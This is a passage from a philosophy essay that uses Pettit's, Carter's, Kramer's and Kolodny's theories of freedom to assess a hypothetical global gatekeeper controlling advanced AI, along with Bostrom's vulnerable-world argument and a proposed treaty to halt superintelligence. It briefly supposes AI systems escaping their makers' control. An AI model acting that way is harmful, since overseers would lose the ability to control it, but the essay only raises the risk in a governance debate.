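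The test applies to the *sovereign liberties*, which are the choices that every people can exercise at once. Pettit's sovereign liberties are narrower than the freedom rulers had after the Westphalian treaties of the seventeenth century, when they could do more or less as they wished within their own territory. They exclude coercing other peoples (except perhaps in retaliation), oppressing one's own, taking more than a fair share of common resources such as fish stocks, and contributing one-sidedly to "global bads" such as climate change or the spread of antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Pettit leaves the exact list to long debate among states, and he wants an international order to protect whatever they settle on.

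Whether building advanced AI belongs on the list probably depends on the system. With enough chips, every people could train a model for its schools and clinics without endangering anyone else. A system that could escape its makers' control would be more like the resistant bacteria, because the harm would cross borders. No people, including the gatekeeper's own, could then claim a sovereign liberty to build it. A gatekeeper that kept building such systems while forbidding others to would be claiming a liberty that peoples cannot all have.

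It also matters who decides which systems are dangerous. For Pettit, that kind of decision should follow standards that all states can recognise. If the gatekeeper decided alone, it would also decide the extent of other states' sovereign liberties, and could narrow them whenever it disliked a rival's project.

### Whose freedom a state or a firm can lose

States and firms can come under another's power, but Pettit counts the harm only through its effect on individuals. In the 2016 article he says explicitly that he sees nothing bad in the domination of a corporate body as such, although Southwood notes that the 2012 book included certain groups among a society's citizens, which might suggest a broader view.

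Pettit objects to the domination of a state because of how it affects the state's citizens. If citizens control their government but an outsider can block its laws, they no longer fully control the laws they live under. A limit that the state has freely accepted by treaty does not have this effect. On this account, when a state fails the straight-talk test, it is the citizens who lose freedom.

This argument works only so far as the state represents its people. Citizens of a dictatorship have no control over their government, so an outsider can't take it from them. If the gatekeeper refuses a dictator a training permit, the dictator loses power, but his subjects lose no freedom in this way. If his police start carrying out the gatekeeper's wishes, however, his subjects may acquire a second master, and they can then complain on their own behalf. A dictator with a large enough army might also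 speak as frankly as he liked to every foreign government while his subjects had no say at all. Pettit thinks even the best existing states fall short of proper popular control, so the complaint is a matter of degree. He would not let one powerful state remedy the shortfall at its own discretion. He accepts intervention only on widely recognised standards, and he wants states to give aid jointly because a single benefactor could make the people it helped dependent on its goodwill.

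For a firm, the individuals to consider are its owners, its employees and the people who rely on its products. The owners' freedom to trade is a basic liberty, but only under property rules that their society accepts, and those rules might reasonably require a licence for medical software. The employees are free to change jobs, so they have little to fear from the gatekeeper's power over their firm if other firms would hire them. They would have much more to fear if every employer in the industry relied on the gatekeeper's models, because changing jobs would leave them dependent on the same power.

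### The verdict on each dependent

The right test depends partly on what kind of body the gatekeeper is. The eyeball test fits a private company, and the tough-luck test fits a public authority. In either case, the straight-talk test is the right one for the state. The results are fairly clear in this example because the gatekeeper gives no reasons and hears no appeals.

| Dependent | Whose freedom is at stake | If building AI is not a protected liberty | If building AI is a protected liberty |
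|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Her own | Fails, because the gatekeeper can make her pay for publishing | Fails |
| Firm | Its owners and employees | Depends on whether they could trade and work elsewhere | Depends on the same thing, since the firm sells software and does not build models |
| State | Its citizens | Fails if the gatekeeper can use the permit to punish other choices | Fails |

Whether a state passes the eyeball test depends only partly on whether building AI is a protected liberty. Even if peoples have no right to train advanced AI, speaking freely at an international meeting is surely among the sovereign liberties, and the gatekeeper could punish a state for voting against it there by revoking its permit.

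The remedy depends on whether building AI is a protected liberty. If it is not, the gatekeeper could satisfy the test by submitting to an enforceable rule that permits depend only on safety. The state would still need permission to build, but it could vote as it pleased. If building is protected, such a rule would help only if the state helped set and apply the safety standard, because otherwise its project would continue at the gatekeeper's discretion.

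### Objections to the tests

An obvious objection to the eyeball test is that it is vague. Two fair-minded people could disagree about whether an appeals court that takes three years to decide a case is enough protection, and the test gives them no way to settle the matter. Pettit accepts that there is no abstract measure of sufficient protection and offers his tests as intuitive guides. They work well enough for judging a gatekeeper with no appeals court, but poorly for judging the intermediate arrangements that regulators would have to design.

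The test's reliance on local standards is a more serious weakness. Where everyone expects wives to obey their husbands, people may see no good reason for a wife to be afraid. In a published exchange, Haugaard and Pettit agree that unequal social structures often come to seem natural, and so less open to challenge. After two generations under a gatekeeper, ministries might regard asking its permission as ordinary prudence, and the gatekeeper's power would then have shaped the standard used to judge it. Pettit's use of "the strictest local standards" helps as long as some people still hold strict ones. It is also unclear which locality's standards should apply to a gatekeeper with dependents in every country.

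Southwood doubts that the eyeball test supports Pettit's theory at all. He imagines a society in which everyone is about equally dominated, some at work and others at home, and suggests they could look one another in the eye as equals in subordination. A global gatekeeper would create a similar situation, since researchers everywhere would depend on it and have no reason to fear each other. Pettit can reply that they would still have reason to fear the gatekeeper's officials, and that his test covers anyone with the power to interfere. The same reply works for Southwood's society, where each person has somebody to fear.

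Southwood's objection to Pettit's threshold is harder to answer. Pettit wants everyone to have *enough* protection and thinks that this makes their status equal. Southwood argues that if casual workers have less protection under labour law than permanent staff, their status is lower even when both groups are above the threshold. States with two-year permits could likewise argue that their status is lower than that of states with ten-year permits. Southwood suggests that Pettit might defend the threshold as a practical guide for governments and keep exact equality as an ideal for judging societies. That seems a reasonable defence, though it means accepting that people who pass the test may still not be equals.

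Taken literally, the test would exclude blind people and anyone who finds eye contact difficult, but Pettit says that looking others in the eye merely stands for mutual respect. His theory is also mainly about able-minded adults, and this restriction is harder to defend. Jørgensen argues in *Care and its constraints* that the restriction leads Pettit to neglect the stages of life when people most need care, and that without it, his limits on the state's duty to provide care are no longer convincing.

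Others have used republican ideas to address disability. O'Shea's *Disability and Domination* argues that non-domination gives a powerful account of the legal and institutional power that people with mental disorders or cognitive disabilities face. *A life of one's own* (2017) proposes rights to take part in society, contribute to civic life and contest decisions democratically. *Civic Republican Disability Justice* (2018) considers whether non-domination can define disability justice and develops a framework that also includes certain capabilities, or things people are actually able to do and be. These replies distinguish needing help from being at the helper's mercy. The distinction also matters for AI. Many countries will never make their own advanced chips, but they need not fail the straight-talk test for that reason, provided their suppliers cannot cut them off at will.

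The extension from persons to peoples is the least secure part of the theory. States have no authority above them to define and protect their basic liberties, as courts and police do for citizens, so the list of sovereign liberties is still largely unwritten. An authority strong enough to enforce the list might dominate the states beneath it. Pettit answers that international agencies should act only for reasons and through procedures that all their members can recognise, and that weaker states should band together where those agencies fall under the influence of stronger ones. Banding together would be of limited use against a gatekeeper that controlled the only source of advanced AI, unless the weaker states controlled something it needed.

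Pettit's straight-talk test requires the removal only of obstacles to plain speech that are "remediable over the long haul", presumably to excuse permanent facts, such as one country's being much larger than another. But if a gatekeeper made its position truly permanent, the obstacle it created would no longer be remediable, and a strict reading of the test would excuse it too. Pettit could avoid this result by excusing only obstacles that no agent created.

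## Critics who place the harm in likely interference or in inferior rank

A gatekeeper fails Pettit's tests because of power that it may never use. Other philosophers dislike servility as much as he does but think he misidentifies the harm. Defenders of negative liberty believe the harm is the interference that the power makes likely, while Niko Kolodny believes it is one person's inferior rank to another. Both positions can explain much of what republicans say about the researcher, but they disagree with republicans most sharply about a gatekeeper that is certain to behave well.

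### What a feared power takes away

Ian Carter (2007), in *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, starts from the definition that a person is unfree to do something only if other people have made it impossible. If a neighbour builds a wall too high to climb, Carter is unfree to enter the garden. He is free to enter if he could climb the wall with a huge effort, or if the neighbour opens a door in it and credibly threatens to kill him for walking through. By this definition, a researcher who expects to lose her licence for publishing is still free to publish, so the definition seems unlikely to help her.

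Carter excludes threats because they work as offers do, by changing which option a person prefers. An offer of $10,000 to leave a parking space empty will usually be more effective than a $10 fine for using it. If the fine took away the freedom to park, so would the offer, and few people who think of freedom as the absence of obstacles would accept that.

He brings threats back into the account by distinguishing a specific freedom from overall freedom, which depends on the actions a person can perform *in combination*. Carter is probably free to shoot a policeman on Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, but he is not free to do all three, because someone would lock him up after the first. A bandit's victim who hears "your money or your life" can keep the money or walk away, but not both.

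If the gatekeeper is sure to retaliate, the researcher is in the victim's position. She can publish her criticism today or run experiments on the gatekeeper's models tomorrow, but not both.

Her loss grows with the amount of work she could have done. Suppose she has ten future projects that all need the gatekeeper's models, and could carry out any selection of them. Together with publishing, that makes 11 possible actions, and the number of ways to do at least one of them is

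2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047

If publishing ends her access, she can no longer combine publishing with any of the projects. This removes 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations, almost half of her total, without removing any specific freedom, although counting every combination equally is a simplification.

Carter also accounts for the probability that others will prevent each combination. Someone with a 99 per cent chance of being stopped is much less free than someone with a 1 per cent chance. If the researcher faces a 2 per cent chance of retaliation, as in the earlier calculation of her fears, her expected loss is 0.02 × 1,023, or about 20 combinations, which is about 1 per cent of the total.

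For Carter, this loss begins when the gatekeeper becomes disposed to retaliate, even if it has told nobody. Someone who correctly anticipates a penalty loses as much freedom as someone who has been threatened with one. Carter can therefore explain why people restrain themselves under a gatekeeper that has never threatened anyone. He also counts penalties that work through third parties. If the gatekeeper called the researcher irresponsible and universities then refused to let her use their laboratories, the gatekeeper would have helped to restrict her freedom, even though the universities made their own decisions.

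This account also covers self-censorship, because Carter distinguishes being free to act from *acting freely*. Joseph Goebbels joked that anyone in Nazi Germany was free to write what he liked as long as he was not afraid of the concentration camp. Carter replies that, until their arrest, people who were afraid were as free to write as those who were not. But on one definition he discusses, those who kept quiet out of fear acted unfreely, while those with nothing critical to write did not. A frightened researcher and a contented colleague may likewise have lost the same combinations, but on this definition only the frightened one acts unfreely in keeping silent.

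Matthew Kramer (2010) defends a closely related view in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*. He also distinguishes particular freedoms from a person's overall quantity of liberty but, unlike Carter, thinks people are neither free nor unfree to do what they could not have done even if nobody had stopped them. On his view, a gatekeeper that refused a training permit to a state with no engineers would not make that state unfree to train a model. The middle-sized state in the example has engineers and money, so a refusal would make it unfree to train one.

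Carter calls the conclusion of these arguments the "equivalent-judgements thesis". In *How Are Power and Unfreedom Related?* (2008), he explains that people who define freedom differently can still make very similar judgements about who is freer than whom. He doesn't claim that the two definitions mean the same thing. But if he is right, republicans have described a real loss and wrongly concluded that negative liberty cannot account for it. Servility under a gatekeeper would be a familiar response to expected interference, and explaining it would not require a new idea of freedom.

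### Flattery and small risks

Pettit's doorkeeper argument was meant to show that negative liberty absurdly implies that people can free themselves by flattery. Kramer answers with a story that Moen (2023) retells in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*. Barry, a large bully, stops Ernest from eating an apple but lets him eat it after Ernest grovels. Kramer argues that the grovelling gave Ernest no new freedom, because he was free all along to grovel and then eat the apple. He lacked the freedom to eat it without grovelling, which Barry had taken away.

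The same reasoning applies to the researcher who can publish safely only if she adds a preface praising the gatekeeper. She could always have published with the preface, but needing it makes her less free because she cannot leave it out and still be sure of keeping her access. This seems a good answer to Pettit wherever the powerful party expects flattery.

It does not help with a gatekeeper that would leave her alone whatever she wrote, since no combination is then missing. Carter and Kramer accept this implication. According to Goldwater, they concede that whether a slave suffers interference becomes a matter of likelihood. On their view, a slave whose master was certain never to interfere would lose no freedom through the master's power. Many people will think this gets slavery wrong. A defender of negative liberty can reply that no real master was ever certain to behave well, and that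 what we know about real masters may influence our judgement about the imaginary one.

In *Freedom from Fear* (2007), Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson share Carter and Kramer's view that people are unfree in proportion to how likely interference is. *Being Free Feeling Free*, an article on race, gender and domination, objects that where the law makes violent attacks very rare, this view implies that people who fear them are reacting irrationally to a tiny risk. The article argues that republican theory, suitably amended, can explain what is wrong with their situation.

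The researcher's fear is easier to defend as rational. A 2 per cent risk reduces her combinations by only about 1 per cent, but it stops her from publishing because she values her access a hundred times more than the paper. Carter could accept this, since his measure deliberately ignores what people want. But it means a very small loss of negative freedom can produce a lot of self-censorship. Even if a survey found widespread silence among researchers, we could infer little from it about how much freedom they had lost by his measure.

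Pettit replied to Goodin and Jackson in *Freedom and Probability* (2008). Simpson, whose own objection comes next, cites the article for two of Pettit's claims: that people cannot make themselves free by winning the favor of the powerful, and that likelihood matters when a dominating group does not yet exist but might form. Pettit gives likelihood no such role once somebody holds the power. In his 2026 paper, he says that a person under another's power has grounds for concern about both the chance of interference, which becomes less serious as it falls, and the power itself, which remains a concern however unlikely interference is.

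The two sides still disagree when there is no chance of interference. In *Domination and Freedom*, Boccacci (2023) takes a middle position, arguing that domination reduces the value of people's freedom but not its amount. On this view, a researcher under a kind gatekeeper might have as many options as an independent one, but good reason to think her freedom is worth less. This would allow a complaint about her status without changing the definition of freedom.

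The dispute may matter less for institutions than for definitions. Moen points out that reliably enforced legal rights are usually the best way to make interference unlikely, and people also need them to pass the eyeball test. The two theories diverge only when further protection closes more options than it keeps open. This could happen if the gatekeeper were already very unlikely to retaliate and a new court of appeal would make every licence take a year longer. Carter's measure might count against the court because the delay would remove more combinations of options than the court protected. A republican might accept the delay so that researchers no longer depended on the gatekeeper's restraint.

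### Could anyone escape domination?

If power reduces freedom even when its use is unlikely, republicans need to explain which powers count. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that they have no useful way to do this, because some group of people acting together could always overpower any individual.

Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could interfere with him together, though none could alone. At first, one master is eager to interfere and the others refuse. The slave is plainly dominated, since either of the others could change their mind. Simpson argues that the slave is still dominated if all three refuse. He would still have good reason to ingratiate himself with them, and he is safe only because of their goodwill, which Pettit does not accept as protection.

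Simpson's more realistic version concerns a young Dalit, a member of the group once called "untouchable", who draws water from a well that upper castes also use. He could fight off one attacker but not several. In this example, everyone in the village has sincerely rejected the caste system, and he no longer even thinks about the danger. Only the villagers' moral convictions prevent them from combining against him. Simpson argues that if a master's convictions don't make a slave free, the villagers' convictions cannot make this man free either.

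Simpson argues that everyone, including presidents and generals, lives among people who could combine against them. The law cannot remove the problem because it depends on people who could also combine. Simpson adds that Pettit cannot deny that loose groups have power, because his theory relies on citizens' ability to resist their government together. Citizens with that ability can also crush any individual among them, while the government dominates them all if they lack it. Simpson concludes that freedom has to depend partly on civic virtue, which Pettit's theory does not allow.

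Kolodny makes a similar objection, that it seems you would suffer interference if everyone else turned against you. Pettit replies that this confuses domination, which is the power of an existing agent, with the risk of domination, which is the chance that such an agent might appear.

In Pettit's view, a group counts as an existing agent only if its members know they can act together. He gives the example of someone who walks into a café full of hostile racists. The group dominates the newcomer if each customer knows that the others would support him in ordering the newcomer out. If each is hostile but doesn't know that he would have any support, the group has the strength to interfere but not yet the power.

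Citizens who restrain a government do know that they can act together, so Pettit needs a further argument for them. He describes them as a team with ready-made plans for a few occasions, such as elections, lawsuits and protests, but no shared plan for persecuting a fellow citizen. Similarly, drivers can avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but this doesn't enable them to attack cyclists together. Kolodny objects that the people could persecute someone simply by ceasing to restrain the government. Pettit answers that they would need a plan for that too, and that drivers who jointly follow the rules have no plan for jointly abandoning them.

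The argument works better for a nation of drivers than for a village, where a few people at a well could start an attack without any formal organization, perhaps after a single shout. Simpson thinks it implausible that domination begins only when such a group forms a joint intention, since the slave depends on the masters' goodwill whether or not they have formed one. Republicans could reply that a group comes closer to dominating someone as it becomes readier to act, but readiness to act is hard to separate from the likelihood of interference, which is the measure their critics propose.

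A less demanding version of the theory avoids part of the problem. Moen reports that Sean Ingham and Frank Lovett defend a moderate republicanism under which freedom requires only common knowledge that people are generally punished for uncontrolled interference. The young man at the well would be free if everyone knew that the police would arrest his attackers. Moen replies that his safety would still depend on the police and on social norms that can change, so the theory does not fully eliminate dependence on other people's wills.

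None of this gives the AI gatekeeper much of a defence, because it is clearly an existing, known agent. It knows what it can do, and it already has staff, records and a procedure for cancelling licences. It could cancel the researcher's licence tomorrow without anyone having to gather a crowd or find out who else would join in.

Republicans still need Pettit's distinction between a risk of domination and actual domination to explain what the gatekeeper adds. If every possible coalition already dominated everyone, one more master would make little difference. Before the gatekeeper existed, the middle-sized state's chip suppliers and their governments could perhaps have cut it off by acting together, but they had no agreement to do so. For Pettit, the state then faced only a risk of domination. It was actually dominated once the suppliers had a joint plan they could carry out when they chose,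 or once one of them could cut it off alone.

The distinction also affects the design of a remedy. A coalition of states strong enough to restrain the gatekeeper might turn against one of its own members. Pettit's account of teams suggests giving the coalition a narrow power, such as the power to block the cancellation of a permit but not to cancel permits itself.

### Kolodny's complaint about inferior rank

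Kolodny says the republicans inspired him, but in *The Pecking Order* (2023) he argues that they misdescribe what is wrong with having a master. He thinks the main problem is that the master ranks above you, and that every person has a claim against being set beneath another in a social hierarchy. He calls this condition *subordination*, and his extreme examples are bondage and caste. He suggests that our distaste for it descends from the pecking orders of other social animals, which human self-consciousness has transformed.

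Pettit, comparing Kolodny's theory with his own, identifies three forms of subordination in it. One person may have power over another, have greater power than another over the rest of society, or receive more respect, courtesy and willing service than another for no good reason. A gatekeeper could create the last two between people who have no power over each other. If licensed researchers were invited everywhere and unlicensed ones were treated as amateurs, Kolodny could object even though no licensed researcher could interfere with an unlicensed one. On his own theory, Pettit could object only if this treatment put somebody's basic liberties at risk.

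Subordination also requires awareness of the difference in power. The stronger person may exercise the power in a way that the weaker one notices, or may endorse it, for instance by welcoming it or accepting gifts meant to placate. Or the weaker person may submit, by feeling fear or gratitude or pretending to. Insincere submission is enough, so the researcher's preface would count even if she didn't mean it.

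Pettit separates the causal claim from the status claim, but Kolodny connects them, because he thinks deference is one of the things that can turn a difference in power into a difference in rank. Evidence about whether dependents flatter or fear a gatekeeper therefore bears directly on Kolodny's moral complaint, although it cannot establish Pettit's.

Kolodny argues that an inequality is less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, when it is *tempered*. It may be tempered because it is brief, limited to one setting or easy to escape, or because it exists under egalitarian rules or between people who are otherwise equals. A gatekeeper's power is tempered somewhat because it is limited to one technology, but that limit will temper it less if schools, clinics and workplaces all come to depend on the technology. Nobody can escape a global gatekeeper by changing suppliers.

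### Can officials be anyone's superiors?

Kolodny thinks it is a category mistake to rank a person below a collective body, so on his view the researcher cannot be the inferior of a government agency or a company. But he observes that the state, "when the robes and badges are stripped away", is other people. So she might still be the inferior of the individuals who run the gatekeeper.

He gives five conditions under which officials can have power over citizens without being their superiors:

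- Impersonal reasons justify the difference in power.
- Officials use their power only to serve such reasons.
- Their decisions apply to themselves as well as to everyone else.
- Citizens have equal opportunity to influence how officials use the power.
- Officials answer to citizens for what they do, and citizens do not answer to officials in the same way.

The well-meaning gatekeeper does quite well on the first two, because it took control to prevent a disaster and grants most applications. It does badly on the others, because its own developers are exempt from its ban on rival systems, and foreign researchers can neither influence its officials nor hold them to account. On Kolodny's theory, the researcher has a plausible complaint against the people who decide on her licence, if she is aware of their power in one of the ways he describes. She need not have met them, because although he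 requires a genuine relationship for subordination, he applies the idea to officials and citizens generally, most of whom never meet.

He leaves open whether equal influence is strictly necessary. If it isn't, the gatekeeper could meet his other conditions without giving foreigners a vote, by binding its own developers to its rules and answering complaints from abroad. Where he does ask for equal influence, his formal requirement is only that each person's vote would have the same chance of deciding the outcome if every pattern of other votes were equally likely. An international agency with one vote per state could satisfy this even if the same bloc won every time. To pass Pettit's tough-luck test, the states that kept losing would also need good reason to put their defeats down to bad luck.

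### Pettit's response to Kolodny

Pettit thinks words such as "master" and "servitude" refer first to power rather than rank, and that people at a master's mercy would complain about their vulnerability before they complained about their rank. But he doesn't claim that this settles the matter. Slavery and caste are wrong for so many reasons that they can support both theories.

Pettit's main criticism of Kolodny's theory is that it allows attitudes to end subordination while leaving the power intact. On that theory, Pettit says, Nora's problem would be solved if Torvald regretted his legal power over her and never used it. The weaker party could also solve it by defiance. The law would be useful but not strictly necessary, and it would not be sufficient, because people might keep their old feelings about rank after a reform. Pettit compares legal protection against domination to antibodies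 in the blood, which make a person immune whether or not the person knows about them.

He also thinks Kolodny's theory encourages people to blame the weak. If defiance would end a researcher's subordination, she has a reason to be defiant and may have only herself to blame if she is not.

Both points seem overstated. By Pettit's own summary, exercising power, endorsing it and submitting to it are each enough to produce subordination. Torvald's goodwill would therefore not end the subordination while Nora went on flattering him, and a researcher's defiance would not end it while officials enjoyed and used their power over her. Both sides would need the right attitudes. Pettit is still right that a change of attitude could remove the whole complaint without any change in the gatekeeper's power.

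In the last section of his paper, he applies the same criticism to the state. He argues that it is unclear whether Kolodny's conditions for officials are rules a constitution must impose or moral standards officials should follow. He reads some of Kolodny's remarks as favouring the second. If so, officials could stop being anyone's superiors just by choosing to behave well. If a constitution imposed the conditions instead, most of them would be part of the rule of law and would also protect people against domination. An AI gatekeeper's promise to consider only safety could therefore mean much more to Kolodny than to Pettit, who would ask what would happen if the gatekeeper broke it.

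Kolodny doubts that republicans can ever make a state's power acceptable. He thinks this would require each citizen to turn the state's commands into commands they gave themselves. Pettit agrees that this is impossible, since citizens disagree about what the state should command. He requires only that they control the state together, through a system that also protects each of them. He offers this as a sketch of how domination could be avoided in principle and does not claim to show that it is feasible.

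### Three gatekeepers that separate the accounts

The theories agree about a gatekeeper whose officials openly punish critics and enjoy their flattery. They disagree about the following cases.

| Gatekeeper | Negative liberty | Non-domination | Non-subordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain never to retaliate | The unused power takes nothing away | Dominates | Depends on the attitudes and conduct of both sides |
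| Unnoticed by the dependent | Reduces freedom if it is likely to interfere | Dominates | Subordinates nobody |
| A committee chosen by lot | Reduces freedom if it is likely to interfere | Dominates | Probably subordinates nobody |

A gatekeeper that is certain never to retaliate can still refuse permission for dangerous projects. Carter would say that such a refusal makes the developer less free, even if it is justified, but that the critic loses no freedom. A republican might say instead that the critic is unfree and the developer is not, if the critic depended entirely on the gatekeeper's kindness and the developer had an adequate share in controlling the licensing rules. Pettit's usual illustration is a man who gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard, with instructions to return it only at 24 hours' notice. The friend interferes with the man by keeping the key overnight, but doesn't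 dominate him. On Kolodny's theory, a kind gatekeeper's officials may still be the critic's superiors if the critic feels grateful to them, since gratitude for the harmless use of power is a form of submission.

In the case of the *unnoticed* gatekeeper, the medical software firm bought the model through a reseller, and the firm's owner did not know that the gatekeeper could switch it off. For Carter, the owner's ignorance is irrelevant. If the gatekeeper would have switched off the model as soon as the firm began working for a rival, the owner was already unable to do that work and keep the software running. For Kolodny, the owner did not have inferior rank during those years, because someone unaware of the gatekeeper's power could neither fear it nor be grateful for its restraint. Awkwardly, this implies that a secret off-switch would create less subordination than one the gatekeeper had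 disclosed. Kolodny could still condemn the secrecy, but for a reason other than rank.

The *committee* has seven members, drawn by lot each year from all licence holders. They can cancel a licence by majority vote without giving reasons, and when their term ends they return to ordinary work under the same rules. No member can cancel a licence alone or hold power for long, and any licence holder might serve next. This tempers the members' power so much that Kolodny would probably not count any of them as a superior, and he holds that the committee itself cannot be one. Carter would care only about how likely the committee was to cancel a licence, so he would welcome a unanimity rule if it made cancellation less likely. For Pettit, the committee is an existing agent that can make and carry out plans. Even if all seven members were friendly, it would dominate the researcher as long as any four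 of them could end her career for any reason they liked. He would want limits on the grounds for cancelling a licence, however the members were chosen.

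## The case for accepting deference to prevent dangerous AI work

A gatekeeper is meant to produce some deference, though republicans and Kolodny treat deference as a sign that something is wrong. If a laboratory abandons a reckless training run because it knows the gatekeeper would stop it, the laboratory has deferred, and most people outside it would be glad. A defender of the gatekeeper can argue that some fear of it is worth accepting for safety when a mistake might kill a large part of humanity.

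### The urn of inventions

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the most general version of this argument. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no global body can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom counts as devastation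 anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would belong to the apocalyptic residual, or over 8,000 in a population of 8 billion. Punishment would not deter them, so the police would have to catch them beforehand. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious activity, and officers check what it finds. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

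Watching individuals would not help if states had strong reasons to use a destructive technology. Bostrom thinks preventing this would require effective global governance. For the purposes of his hypothesis, a single superpower could provide it if it were dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. Such a superpower would closely resemble a global gatekeeper.

Bostrom acknowledges that strong control could harm liberty. Despots could use better surveillance to prevent rebellion, and people who thought everything they said was on record might become "more guarded and blandly conventional". A world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. He does not weigh these harms against the benefits, and he regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that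 it is false. His argument therefore gives a reason to accept strong control, but how strong a reason depends on how likely a black ball is.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that AI developers will learn to control a superintelligence before they build one. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. People could still use existing AI models.

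The coalition would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. It would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, while smaller ones would need no permission. Two models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, used about four and five times the upper limit. To enforce the limits, the coalition would track down existing AI chips and require anyone with the equivalent of more than 16 H100s to keep them in a monitored facility. The H100 is a leading AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

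Limits on chips would not be enough, because each year better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by about two thirds. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. Governments would check on these people through intelligence gathering, interviews and whistleblower programmes. If a country defied the agreement, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the country's projects by other means.

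Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal the world would lose some benefits of better AI, and that governments could abuse the power to centralise chips and track researchers. But they think the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because between one and ten people might control a superintelligence. They suggest limiting abuse through multilateral controls, narrowly defined powers and transparency.

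This coalition differs from the well-meaning gatekeeper because the halt would bind its leaders too, and the United States and China would each check the other's compliance. Other countries would have much less protection, and the coalition might look much like a single gatekeeper to the middle-sized state. The agreement's Executive Council would start with two members, and its designers want few parties to have a say in changing the rules, to allow quick responses.

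### The argument, step by step

Together, the two works support an argument for accepting deference:

1. Some AI work could kill a very large number of people.
2. Some developers will do this work unless somebody stops them.
3. Stopping them requires a power that they believe in and cannot easily escape.
4. Nobody knows exactly where the danger begins, so the limit should be well below the level at which disaster seems likely.
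5. Keeping away from the limit costs little compared with a disaster.
6. It is therefore worth accepting the fear that keeps people away from the limit.

The evidence for the first step is mostly expert opinion, which nobody can check against past cases. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent. They also cite a 2023 survey of respondents drawn from leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperformed people at every task.

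The argument can work with a much smaller risk, however. Suppose a training run has a one-in-a-million chance of causing the smallest loss of life that Bostrom counts as devastation. In a world of 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is

0.000001 × 0.15 × 8,000,000,000 = 1,200

The run would have to do about as much good as saving 1,200 lives to break even. Few products do that, so caution near the limit can look like a small sacrifice for the protection it gives.

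Inhibition, the self-restraint that worries Pettit, makes deference seem an even less burdensome form of insurance against dangerous AI work. If laboratories abandon dangerous projects on their own, inspectors have less to search for and nobody has to bomb a data centre to stop them.

The fifth step is more doubtful. Caution may do little harm in one project but a great deal across thousands, particularly if some would have led to new medicines. Scher and colleagues try to reduce this harm by exempting safe AI built for particular uses, such as self-driving cars. But even if the whole argument succeeds, it justifies only the fear that keeps people away from dangerous work, not a fear of criticising the gatekeeper or voting against it.

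### Deterring the right acts

American free-speech law has a well-developed way of distinguishing useful fear from harmful fear. Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, starts from the idea that a law chills an activity when fear of punishment deters people from it. This is acceptable if the law may properly forbid the activity, since rules are meant to deter forbidden acts, but it is harmful if the law permits the activity.

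People may avoid permitted acts because courts make mistakes and people cannot always predict what a court will decide. A newspaper may drop a true story about a politician for fear that a jury will believe the politician. Schauer argued that the law should account for such errors by leaning towards protecting speech, because he thought it worse to punish protected speech by mistake than to let some harmful speech go unpunished.

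The same reasoning can support a low limit on training. Wrongly allowing a catastrophic run is far worse than wrongly refusing a safe one, so the rules should favour refusal. A defender of the gatekeeper can therefore want strict rules for training and lenient ones for speech without contradiction.

Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, calls Schauer's article the first comprehensive account of the subject but considers the conventional view built on it narrow and empirically weak. He argues that chilled people mostly adapt what they say and do to what they think others expect, rather than simply falling silent. If he is right, clearer rules may not be enough, because people could keep conforming after the legal risk is gone.

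The distinction gives different answers for three things that dependents might do.

Suppose the middle-sized state wants to train a national model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations. The proposed treaty forbids this, so if fear stops the state, the rule has worked. Now suppose the state plans a smaller run of 10²³ operations, which the coalition could approve. If the state distrusts the approval process and cuts the run to just below 10²² operations to avoid asking, it gives up more than 90 per cent of the computation it might have used. A defender could call this chilling effect part of the insurance, which is reasonable as long as schools and clinics can use existing models that serve them well enough.

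Fear of publishing a safety critique usually serves no purpose, since the gatekeeper should want papers that show a safety test is unreliable. But a ban on research that endangers verification might seem to cover a paper that explains how to defeat a test. In that case, the gatekeeper could reasonably ask the researcher to report the method privately and publish only her conclusion that the test fails.

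A rule would chill her speech if it left her guessing which parts she could publish and took away her licence for guessing wrong. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Factsheet Chilling Effect* (2025) lists vague restrictions, excessive costs and disproportionate penalties among the causes of self-censorship. The gatekeeper in the example could easily produce all three, because it gives no reasons and can end a career with one decision.

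Voting against the gatekeeper in an international body does not bring a state closer to breaching the limit on dangerous training, so nobody is safer if the state changes its vote to protect its permit. A defender of deference might object that a successful vote to relax the limits could be very dangerous. The body could deal with that by requiring a large majority for any relaxation, and its members could still vote without fear.

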